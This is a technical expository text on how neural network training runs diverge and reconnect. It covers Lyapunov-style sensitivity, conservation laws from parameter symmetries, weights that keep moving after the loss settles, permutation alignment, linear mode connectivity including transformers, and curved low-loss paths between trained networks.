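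### How fast the runs separate

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where the standard measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent $\Lambda$, the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that if $\Lambda$ is positive, a gap of size $\delta$ grows to size one after about $\log(1/\delta)/\Lambda$ steps.

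The gradient step shows where such growth can come from. If two copies differ by a tiny gap $\delta$, then after one step with the same data they differ by

$$\delta' \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta h$. The gap shrinks if $h$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and stays as it is if $h$ is zero. It grows if $h$ is negative, as on the top of a ridge, or above $2/\eta$, where the steps overshoot by more each time. The convex loss of a linear classifier has no negative curvature, so with a suitable learning rate no gap grows.

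If the growth rate were steady, the distance between copies would increase exponentially and in proportion to the initial push. But Kwok and colleagues found that distances and barriers did not grow exponentially over training, and that the curves for pushes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. A short burst of exponential growth right after the push would be hard to see in curves that span the whole run, so their result mainly rules out a steady rate.

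The term "butterfly effect" may still be apt. A Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small gaps over infinite time, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a system can be sensitive to its initial conditions without a positive exponent. Small changes need only lead eventually to significantly different behaviour, as they do in the ResNet-20 runs.

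Some sensitivity may be unavoidable when networks learn fast. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports, for a range of learning rates, the share of initial weights with a positive Lyapunov exponent over a limited period of training. The networks reached 90% accuracy soonest at the learning rates where this share approached 100%.

Still larger steps can make the outcome erratic even without random batches. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports this for a three-layer network trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 categories. The norm of the final weights varied smoothly with the step size up to a threshold, and unpredictably beyond it. Maps of the final loss against the initial weights showed fractal patterns, so in this setting even a target set defined by low loss could have a basin with an irregular boundary.

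*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a two-layer network that learns eight random data points. Its training can meet the conditions for a riddled basin, in which every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere, so any perturbation, however small, might change the outcome.

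### Directions without a restoring force

A copy perturbed late in training usually stays in the same region of low loss but ends at a different point. Early sensitivity does not explain this lasting difference in the weights. One reason for it is that the region has flat directions, along which the loss does not change and the gradient is zero.

Parameter symmetries create some of these directions. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out the consequences for three symmetries that are common in networks. One of them concerns neurons with the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights $u$ (including its bias, a constant added to the input) by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights $v$ by $c$ has no effect on the network's function. The loss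 $L(cu, v/c)$ is therefore the same for every $c$, and its derivative at $c = 1$ is zero:

$$\langle u, \nabla_u L\rangle - \langle v, \nabla_v L\rangle = 0 .$$

Under gradient flow, where $\dot u = -\nabla_u L$ and $\dot v = -\nabla_v L$, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right) = -2\big(\langle u, \nabla_u L\rangle - \langle v, \nabla_v L\rangle\big) = 0 .$$

The two-weight network obeys the same law. In a large network it holds for every ReLU neuron separately, and a push that alters one of these differences alters it for good. The other two symmetries lead to similar laws:

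| Change that leaves the loss the same | Where it occurs | What gradient flow keeps constant |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by it | ReLU neurons | Squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |
| Multiplying a group of weights by a positive number | Before batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's inputs to a standard spread | Squared length of the group |
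| Adding the same number to a group of weights | Before the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities | Sum of the group |

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, counted the flat directions. In a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons and at least 100 inputs or outputs, rescaling gives 100 flat directions if the hidden neurons are ReLUs. If the network is linear, mixing the hidden neurons in any invertible way gives 10,000. Reordering neurons gives none, because it jumps between separate points. They also found that common initialization methods confine the conserved quantities to a narrow range, so ordinary runs reach only a small part of the set of minima.

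Most flat directions in a large network probably come instead from having more weights than training examples. As Zhao and colleagues note, Yaim Cooper proved in 2018 that the minima of such a network usually form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the surface has 950,000 dimensions, far more than the network has neurons.

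### Weight decay, finite steps and noise

The conservation laws are exact only for gradient flow on the plain loss. Kunin and colleagues derived what happens to them in more realistic training. Let $D = \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2$ for one ReLU neuron, let $\lambda$ be the strength of weight decay, and let time $t$ advance by $\eta$ with each step. Then

$$D(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}D(0) + \eta\int_0^t e^{-2\lambda(t-\tau)}\left(\|\nabla_u L\|^2 - \|\nabla_v L\|^2\right)d\tau .$$

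The first term is the remaining influence of the starting value, which weight decay erases. The second is the accumulated effect of finite steps. Predictions from equations of this kind matched measurements on a 16-layer image classifier almost perfectly.

Weight decay thus supplies a restoring force that the loss lacks. In the two-weight network, it would make the two weights equal in size, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for one of their networks, the first term takes about 35,000 steps to halve, longer than an entire ResNet-20 run in the butterfly experiments. Weight decay also does not counteract rotations of the hidden layer, which leave a linear network's function unchanged, because they do not change the sum of squares that weight decay reduces.

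Finite steps add a drift of their own. For weights before a batch normalization layer, the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the weight vector $\theta$, so by Pythagoras's theorem a step changes the squared length to

$$\|\theta - \eta g\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Every step makes the weight vector a little longer. The symmetry holds for any data, so the gradient of each random batch is also perpendicular to the symmetry direction and cannot push the weights directly along it. Noise only speeds up the drift, by making the gradients longer.

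If the learning rate stays constant, the lengthening of the weight vector from finite steps and its shrinking from weight decay eventually balance. The vector does not stop turning, and each step then rotates it by an angle of about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, which is roughly a quarter of a degree with the same two settings.

### Loss that settles while the weights keep moving

A target set with one point assumes that an undisturbed run settles at a point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, where a stationary point is a weight setting at which the gradient of the loss is zero. They trained a 101-layer classifier for ImageNet, lowering the learning rate every 30 passes through the data. Within each period the loss levelled off, but the gradient stayed roughly as large as before.

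They ruled out several simple explanations. Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result, and the smaller rates led to larger gradients. Extending one run to 300 passes brought no clear progress after about the fiftieth. Estimating a gradient from a sample of images exaggerates its size, but as the sample grew to 160,000 images, the estimate levelled off near 0.7 instead of falling to zero. The effect was stronger in a language model, Transformer-XL, whose loss is differentiable everywhere, so the kinks in ReLU neurons cannot be the cause. The gradient did go to zero on CIFAR-10, where the network fits its training images almost perfectly, which limits how large the gradient can be.

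Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect by running gradient descent on a function of two variables, $100\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$, whose greatest curvature is 100. Gradient descent converges to a minimum with a step size of 0.01, but with 0.04, which is above the threshold of $2/100$, it keeps moving among a few points. The loss rises and falls from step to step, but its running average settles because the run visits the points in a regular pattern.

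They describe this with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over weights that one more training step leaves unchanged. If the weights follow such a distribution, the expected loss stays constant even though the weights keep moving. For networks with weight decay and small enough initial weights, they prove that the change in loss per step, averaged over the first $n$ steps, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with high probability. The theorem does not show that the average loss has a limit or that the loss is low.

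Even if the strict target is a long-run distribution of weights instead of a single point, runs from different starting points may not reach the same one. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), training generally has many invariant distributions, so even the long-run averages can differ between runs. Some properties of the learned function can still have the same distribution regardless of the starting point.

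If the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, the weights stop moving because the steps become tiny, even if the gradient does not vanish. Where they stop depends on both when the schedule ends and the shape of the loss.

### When a run keeps its weights

A deep network reliably reaches the same weights only if it trains undisturbed, with the same seed, the same data order and deterministic arithmetic. In the first fraction of a percent of training, a change to one weight can send ResNet-20 to a separate region of low loss. As training continues, the network can undergo larger changes and still end in the same region, but at different weights. Weight decay can undo part of the displacement along some symmetry directions if training lasts long enough. The clear exception is the linear classifier, which does return to the same weights, at least after a change of a single bit.

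A push just before the end of training also leaves the weights close to the original ones, but only because they have no time to move. To demonstrate recovery, an experimenter would have to show that the final distance is smaller than the push. In the fine-tuning experiments, tiny pushes instead grew into large distances. Allowing a tolerance around the original weights would not help much either. On CIFAR-10, the tolerance would have to be about 40 to include the perturbed copies, whether the push was 0.001% or 1%.

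## Returning to the same weights up to symmetry

Part of the distance between two trained networks may come from the order of the neurons within each layer. This order is arbitrary, so two runs could learn the same neurons in different positions and end far apart in weight space. The next target set in the chain allows for this by including a trained network's whole orbit, which is every weight setting that parameter symmetries can turn it into.

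### Exchanging two neurons

Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\sigma(u_1 x) + v_2\,\sigma(u_2 x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z).$$

With $u = (1, -1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the network computes $|x|$. Exchanging the neurons gives $u = (-1, 1)$ with the same $v$, which only reorders the terms of the sum and leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, however, both incoming weights are zero and the network returns 0 for every input. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1, the correct output is 1 for both, and the loss is the mean squared error. The loss is then 0 at both settings and 1 at the midpoint, so there is a loss barrier of 1 on the straight line between them.

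A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings. In matrix form, let $W_1$ hold the incoming weights, $W_2$ the outgoing weights, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and the second because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. With several hidden layers, the total number of orderings is the product of the numbers for each layer. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports about $10^{3498}$ copies for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and $10^{55109}$ for a standard 50-layer image classifier.

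ReLU networks also have the rescaling symmetry described earlier. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have larger families of symmetries, which Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer divides the list by its overall size before reading it. Rotations and reflections, which are represented by orthogonal matrices, do not change that size, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the neighbouring weight matrices to compensate.

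Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate one word to another, allow still more freedom. They use two weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_QMM^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top ,$$

so the head computes the same thing after the change.

Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which a softmax over learned scores decides how much each of several subnetworks, or experts, contributes. Reordering the experts along with their scores leaves the model's output unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every score, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that the scoring mechanism has no other symmetries, except in degenerate cases.

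### Why seeds pick arbitrary copies

Gradient descent treats all reordered copies of a network alike. Let $P$ now reorder the full list of weights $\theta$ in a way that exchanges neurons. The loss is unchanged, so $L(P\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $P^\top\nabla L(P\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$, and since $P^\top = P^{-1}$,

$$\nabla L(P\theta) = P\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

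A gradient step from the reordered weights therefore leads to

$$P\theta - \eta\nabla L(P\theta) = P\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

which is the reordered result of the original step. The same holds for the loss on any single batch. If one run starts at $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_T$, a run that starts at $P\theta_0$ and uses the same batches ends at $P\theta_T$. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

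Training programs draw a layer's initial weights independently from one distribution, so $\theta_0$ and $P\theta_0$ are equally likely. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that independent runs therefore end at different members of an orbit. If a run ends in some region of weight space with probability $p$, it ends in each reordered copy of that region with the same probability. If the $n!$ copies do not overlap, their probabilities add up to at most one, so $p \le 1/n!$. For a layer of ten neurons, that is at most one run in 3.6 million. Runs would reach a target set containing only one copy of a solution this rarely even if small pushes had no effect on training.

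The derivation needs $P^\top = P^{-1}$, which rescalings do not satisfy. In the two-weight network with a required product of 1, the settings (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) both double their input. One gradient step of size 0.1 takes them to (1.9, 0.8) and (3.95, 0.1), whose products are 1.52 and about 0.40. Training from a random seed is therefore equally likely to reach any reordered copy, but the same is not true of rescaled copies. Rotations satisfy the condition, but only plain gradient descent commutes with them. Adam, an optimizer popular for transformers, adapts the step size of each weight separately, so rotating the weights before a step generally gives a different result from rotating them after it.

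### The one-basin conjecture

Treating a whole orbit as one outcome removes the arbitrary choice among copies, but runs still end in different orbits. Showing this doesn't require a search through permutations, because networks in the same orbit would classify every image the same way. The pairs that Summers and Dinneen compared disagreed on more than 10% of the test images.

A weaker claim could still be true. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured that, once one accounts for permutations, the straight line between two solutions of stochastic gradient descent will likely have no loss barrier. This allows the two networks to compute different functions, as long as some permutation puts them in the same low-loss basin. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had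 failed to refute it. They also gave a first theoretical result, which, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), covers untrained two-layer networks with random weights.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the conjecture for sufficiently wide networks. In a weak version, each pair of networks may have its own permutation. In the stronger version, which Ainsworth and colleagues give, one can permute most solutions so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Only the stronger version puts most runs into one class for a target set, because pairwise matches might join network A to B and B to C but leave a barrier between A and C. Similarly, a tolerance on the loss can match neighbouring values without sorting them into classes.

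For linear networks, Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering neurons joins all the separate components of the zero-loss set if the hidden layers have at least two neurons. The components differ in the signs of the determinants of the weight matrices, and exchanging two neurons flips such a sign. The two-weight network has only one hidden neuron, so no exchange is possible and its two branches remain separate. The theorem allows the connecting paths to bend, whereas the conjecture is about straight lines.

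### Weight matching

To test the conjecture, one has to find a good permutation among an astronomical number. Weight matching, the fastest of three methods in *Git Re-Basin*, looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings network B closest to network A:

$$\min_\pi \|\theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\|^2 .$$

Reordering the neurons does not change the length of $\theta_B$, so minimizing the distance between $\theta_A$ and $\pi(\theta_B)$ is the same as maximizing their inner product $\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B)$. For the two copies of the absolute-value network, the squared distance is 8 in the original order and 0 after swapping the two neurons in one copy.

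With one hidden layer, the task resembles assigning workers to jobs. Each pairing of a neuron in A with one in B gets a score for how similar their weights are, and standard algorithms quickly find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. With more layers, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming connections of the next, so the scores depend on each other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one. (Results of this kind assume that P and NP differ.)

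The first method finds an approximate solution. It goes through the layers in random order, finding the best assignment for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no data. The second method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same images. The third, which is the slowest, trains the permutation itself to lower the loss at the midpoint of the line, and it gave slightly better results.

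All three removed the barrier between classifiers of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching also connected 20-layer ResNets trained from different seeds without a barrier, but only when they were much wider than usual. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report that the necessary width is 32 times the standard for these ResNets and 4 times for VGG-16, another image classifier. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

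Later measurements confirm the role of width. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) found that the same matching method lowered the midpoint barrier from 3.29 to 2.04 for a ResNet of normal width, and from 2.64 to 0.51 for one eight times as wide. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still reports large barriers after matching for ResNet-20 at its normal width and at twice that width. But widening a network does not always lower the barrier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) shows that, in the two-layer networks it studies, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and falls again as the width grows.

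A barrier that remains after matching is weak evidence against the conjecture, because a better permutation may exist. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Averaging the weights can also hurt performance by itself. In *REPAIR*, Jordan and colleagues (2022) found that activations vary much less in a deep interpolated network than in the two networks it was made from, and that rescaling them recovers some of the lost performance.

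Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss weight settings by hand that no permutation can connect linearly. Low loss therefore does not guarantee that two solutions share a basin up to permutation. If the conjecture holds, it is because the inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent favors solutions that do.

### Rotating transformers into line

Reordering alone works less well for transformers, which have other symmetries as well. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) from four seeds, and two small language models of the GPT-2 type. They aligned the feed-forward neurons and attention heads by permutation and the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix. In learned matching, they start from the result of weight matching and then train the alignment to lower the loss at points near the middle of the line. For comparison,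 they repeated the learning with the residual stream restricted to permutations. The loss barriers on test data were:

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

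The last two rows both involve learning, so the difference between them shows the effect of the wider symmetry. Weight matching also rotates the stream, but without learning it still leaves a barrier of 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Theus and colleagues compared the alignments before and after learning and found that learning barely changed the permutations but made many small corrections to the rotation.

A path without a barrier is a real property of the two orbits, even though learned matching optimizes nearly the same quantity that the table reports, because every alignment it tries leaves the network's function intact. The GPT-2 result is less complete, with a barrier of 0.41. This means that, at the worst point on the line, the typical probability of the correct next token is about a third lower than the two models' own losses would suggest. Without alignment, it is lower by a factor of about 77.

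### The twin that matching did not bring back

The butterfly experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Kwok and colleagues perturbed one of two identical copies of a ResNet-20 early in training, and weight matching did not lower the final barrier between the copies. They acknowledge that matching gives only an upper bound on the barrier that the best permutation would leave. But they think it unlikely that matching missed a better permutation, because even imperfect matching had lowered the barrier somewhat in earlier work on networks with different initial weights. They conclude that the perturbation makes the copies differ in function, not just in the order of their neurons.

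Differences in width explain much of the conflict. The copies had the normal width of ResNet-20, and at that width matching does not remove the barrier between independent networks either. Matching still helps independent networks a little and copies not at all, and equivariance suggests why. Independent networks start with their neurons in unrelated orders, which matching can undo, but the two copies start with the same order, so there may be nothing to undo. Benzing and colleagues, cited by Ainsworth and colleagues, found that a permutation obtained at the end of training can also connect two networks at initialization. This fits the explanation because it suggests that the order of the neurons goes back to the start of the run.

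The copies' internal representations show that they differ in function, but this alone does not explain the barrier, because wide networks that connect well after alignment also differ in function. Kiss and colleagues aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the normal width and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moves in random directions brought no gain. If the partner had been an exact copy, alignment would have placed it at the same point, and the move would have changed nothing. The lower barriers of the wider, shallower network suggest that the barrier between the copies also depends on width. Repeating the butterfly experiment at 16 or 32 times the width would test this.

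### Networks without interchangeable neurons

One can also build networks without permutation symmetry, rather than undoing permutations after training. Lim and colleagues did this by fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants. The positions of the fixed weights differ between neurons but are the same in every run, so each neuron can be identified across runs. Networks trained from different seeds then connected better without alignment than ordinary networks did after weight matching. For a ResNet of normal width, the midpoint barrier was 0.93, against 2.04 for matched ordinary networks, and at eight times the width it was 0.03, against 0.51.

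Removing the permutations lowered the barrier, but the trained networks were still often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary ones. The arbitrary order of neurons therefore can't be the main reason runs end up far apart, at least in these networks. The many flat directions of the loss, which are unrelated to neuron order, are a more likely reason.

The size of the fixed weights mattered in practice. Lim and colleagues prove that suitable patterns of fixed weights rule out all reorderings of neurons, even if the fixed weights are zero, which amounts to deleting connections. But in their experiments they had to make the fixed weights much larger than the trained ones. Bürgin and colleagues tested both zero and large fixed weights. With zeros, digit classifiers trained from different seeds still had a high barrier between them, and reordering neurons lowered it about as well as in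 ordinary networks, so the networks behaved as if they still had the symmetry.

The explanation is that the inputs contain redundant information. Suppose a network has two inputs that are equal in all the data, with one neuron connected only to the first input and another only to the second. Exchanging the two neurons' trainable weights changes the network's function, because its output on an input such as (1, 0) would change, but its outputs on the data stay the same. Images have similar redundancy, since a neuron without access to one pixel can get nearly the same information from neighbouring pixels.

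Bürgin and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They generated two random numbers per example and gave them to a network with 20 inputs and most of its connections missing. Runs from different seeds connected without alignment when each number appeared at only one input, but the barrier was high when each appeared at ten.

Their theory also covers large fixed weights. Every neuron can then still compute the same functions on the data, but some functions require much larger trainable weights in one neuron than in another. Weight decay, and the general tendency of gradient descent towards small weights, favour the cheap assignment. How strong this preference is depends on how different the fixed parts of any two neurons look on the data. If the fixed weights have a typical size $s$, the data vary in $k$ dimensions and the layer has $m$ neurons, the smallest difference is with high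 probability at least of the order

$$s\,\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k}.$$

With 64 neurons and $s = 1$, this expression is about 0.02 for $k = 2$, 1.0 for $k = 8$ and 4.4 for $k = 32$. In two dimensions, 64 neurons are so crowded that some pairs are nearly interchangeable. In experiments with such data, the training accuracy halfway between two networks was below the networks' own by 46.4 percentage points for $k = 2$, 15.7 points for $k = 8$ and 6.1 points for $k = 32$.

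A target set based on exact parameter symmetries can thus be too narrow, because it treats weight settings as different even when they give the same outputs on all the data. One could enlarge the orbit to include exchanges that leave those outputs unchanged, but the target would then depend on the data as well as the architecture. Bürgin and colleagues argue that forcing neurons into fixed roles with large fixed weights restricts what a network can learn with trainable weights of a given size.

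### Zero barrier in different orbits

The absolute-value network shows that a zero loss barrier between two networks doesn't imply that they lie in the same orbit. Changing the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (1.1, −0.9) gives a network that multiplies positive inputs by 1.1 and negative ones by −0.9. This is a different function, so the new network lies in a different orbit, but the barrier between the two is zero. There can also be a barrier between networks in the same orbit. Incoming weights of (2, −2) with outgoing weights of (½, ½) still give $|x|$, and a rescaling turns the original network into this one. On the line between them, the output rises to $1.125\,|x|$, which produces a barrier of about 0.016 that no exchange of neurons removes.

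Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of very wide, independently trained networks without aligning them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, the average was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The loss barrier was 0.09, compared with 0.17 after weight matching. Even random reorderings did little harm, so good performance after averaging can't show that two networks this wide have the same neurons in a different order.

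The average works because it runs both networks side by side. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of one layer in networks A and B, and suppose that this layer of the averaged network outputs $2^{-\ell}(a+b)$, where $\ell$ is the number of the layer. The next layer multiplies this by the average of the two weight matrices:

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\,2^{-\ell}(a+b) = 2^{-(\ell+1)}\big(W_Aa + W_Bb + W_Ab + W_Ba\big).$$

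The terms $W_Ab$ and $W_Ba$ describe interference, where one network's weights act on the other's signals. Ito and colleagues found that these terms are small in wide networks. They also found that the ReLU acts almost additively on the two signals, so the same pattern continues in the next layer. The averaged network's final output is the sum of both networks' scores, shrunk by a constant factor. The shrinking makes its predictions too uncertain but doesn't change which category ranks first. To obtain the low barriers, the experimenters therefore had to multiply the scores by a suitable constant before computing the loss.

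The interference is small only if the weight matrices have low rank, meaning they respond to few of the possible directions in a layer's signal. Weaker weight decay raises the rank, and the networks no longer connect. The low barrier therefore depends on the kind of solution that training finds, as it does in *Git Re-Basin*. But weight matching lowers the barrier there by making the two networks more alike, whereas here the barrier is low because the networks hardly interact.

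In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) choose the permutation that minimizes interference between two networks, instead of the usual one that makes their weights most similar. Low-loss lines then appear at smaller widths. They also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding their weights, and the merged network's predictions approximated those from summing the two networks' scores. No parameter symmetry turns a digit classifier into a clothing classifier, so a successful merger of this kind does not show that two runs ended in the same orbit.

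## Reaching the same connected region of low loss

Even when a loss barrier lies on the straight line between two networks, a curved path of low loss may connect them. A looser target set allows for such paths. For a cutoff $\varepsilon$, let $T_\varepsilon$ again be the set of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. The target is the connected component of $T_\varepsilon$ that contains the final weights of a reference run. Another run reaches the target if some path inside $T_\varepsilon$, straight or curved, connects its final weights to those of the reference run.

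### Detours and cutoffs

In the two-weight network with a required product of 1, the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have zero loss. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.16, but the curve $ab = 1$ joins the two settings at zero loss. Even on a path of two straight segments that meet at (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.008.

Connecting weights by curved paths also sorts them into classes, which connecting them by straight lines does not. With a loss cutoff of 0.01, straight lines join (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (0.5, 2), but not (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). If paths can bend, the first two lines together form a path from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2).

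If the lowest possible loss is zero, the smallest cutoff at which two settings share a region is

$$E(\theta,\theta') = \min_{\gamma}\;\max_{0\le t\le 1} L(\gamma(t)),$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all continuous paths from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. This is like the height of the lowest pass between two valleys. It is 0 for (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and ½ for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on different branches. Any path that an experimenter finds gives an upper bound on $E$. A failed search gives no lower bound, which takes a proof.

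The loss along a straight line can overestimate $E$ by any amount. The points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same zero-loss curve, but the loss on the line between them rises to about 300. Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers are unbounded in a broad class of networks whose last two layers allow rescaling. The proof relies on very large weights, which may be why such barriers don't appear in experiments. Zhao and colleagues also show that if a curve of minima has curvature at most $\kappa$ and its ends are a small distance $d$ apart, the straight line between the ends stays within about $\kappa d^2/8$ of the minima.

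### The first low-loss curves

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues reported curves of low loss between trained networks. Garipov's group used a curve with one adjustable point. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, use the same method with the quadratic curve

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2 .$$

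Gradient descent holds the two trained networks $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ fixed and adjusts only $\theta_{12}$ to lower the average loss at random points on the curve. In the two-weight example, $\theta_{12} = (0.75, 0.75)$ bends the curve enough to keep the loss below 0.00013.

Draxler's group used a method called AutoNEB. It starts with the straight line between two trained networks, places movable points on it, and lowers their loss by gradient descent until the loss is low along the whole chain. According to the survey *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), later work found low-loss curves between networks trained with different optimizers, learning rate schedules and image distortions.

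These early results may be weaker than they look. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, noticed that the training program released by Garipov's group uses the same seed for every run by default. When they trained two networks with this default, the cosine similarities between the networks' layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. With a different seed, the similarities were close to zero, and the loss on the best curve they found rose above 1.15. Garipov's group may, however, have changed the seed in its own experiments.

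Tian and colleagues also reran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20. The highest loss on the path was between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with the 0.03 that Draxler's group reported. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task.

### Walking from one network to another

Tian and colleagues then built a more reliable method that needs no reordering of neurons. It repeatedly moves some layers of one network slightly towards the weights of the other, rescales those layers' weights to keep their original spread, and trains the network until its loss is low again. It starts with the layers nearest the input and adds deeper ones in stages, because it gets stuck at the barrier if it moves all layers at once.

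For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method joined networks from different seeds by paths with a training loss of about 0.04 or less, in at least ten repetitions. With more tuning, the loss along one path stayed below 0.006. The method also worked for several newer architectures, including a small transformer, and for networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. The method found a path with a loss below 0.3 between two transformers that AutoNEB had failed to connect. These two are therefore in the same region if the cutoff is 0.3, but it is not known whether they are if the cutoff is much lower.

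Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions of stochastic gradient descent may lie in a single connected region, though they know of no theory that supports this for such networks. The region depends on the data used to compute the loss. Along the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose while the training loss stayed low, so two networks could be connected under a cutoff on the training loss but not under a cutoff on the test loss.

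### Why spare neurons connect minima

The two branches of $ab = 1$ are separate because the network has only one hidden neuron. With a second one it computes $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)x$. Suppose the first neuron is at (1, 1) and the second is idle at (0, 0). The first can then move to (−1, −1) without any rise in the loss:

1. Change $a_2$ to −1. This has no effect, because $b_2$ is zero.
2. Lower $b_1$ from 1 to 0 and $b_2$ from 0 to −1 at the same rate. The sum of the products stays 1, and the second neuron takes over the work.
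3. Change $a_1$ to −1, which has no effect because $b_1$ is now zero.
4. Lower $b_1$ to −1 while raising $b_2$ back to 0, then reset $a_2$ to 0.

In the linear networks that Zhao and colleagues study, the minima fall into separate components. Each hidden layer has exactly as many neurons as there are inputs, and the network needs all of them. Continuous symmetries connect the minima within a component. Any matrix with a positive determinant can change gradually into the identity while staying invertible, and applying each intermediate matrix to a hidden layer and its inverse to the next leaves the network's function unchanged. A matrix with a negative determinant cannot reach the identity without becoming singular, so the components join only once neuron exchanges are allowed.

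With a spare neuron, the exchange can follow a continuous path, because the neurons' roles can be transferred one at a time. Lubana and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Şimşek and colleagues. If every layer has at least one neuron more than it needs to fit the data perfectly, a zero-loss path joins any two zero-loss solutions. The theorem requires certain smooth activations, which excludes the plain ReLU. Another theorem, which Zhao and colleagues summarize, covers piecewise linear activations and every loss cutoff, but it requires more neurons in the first hidden layer than there are training examples, which means over 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

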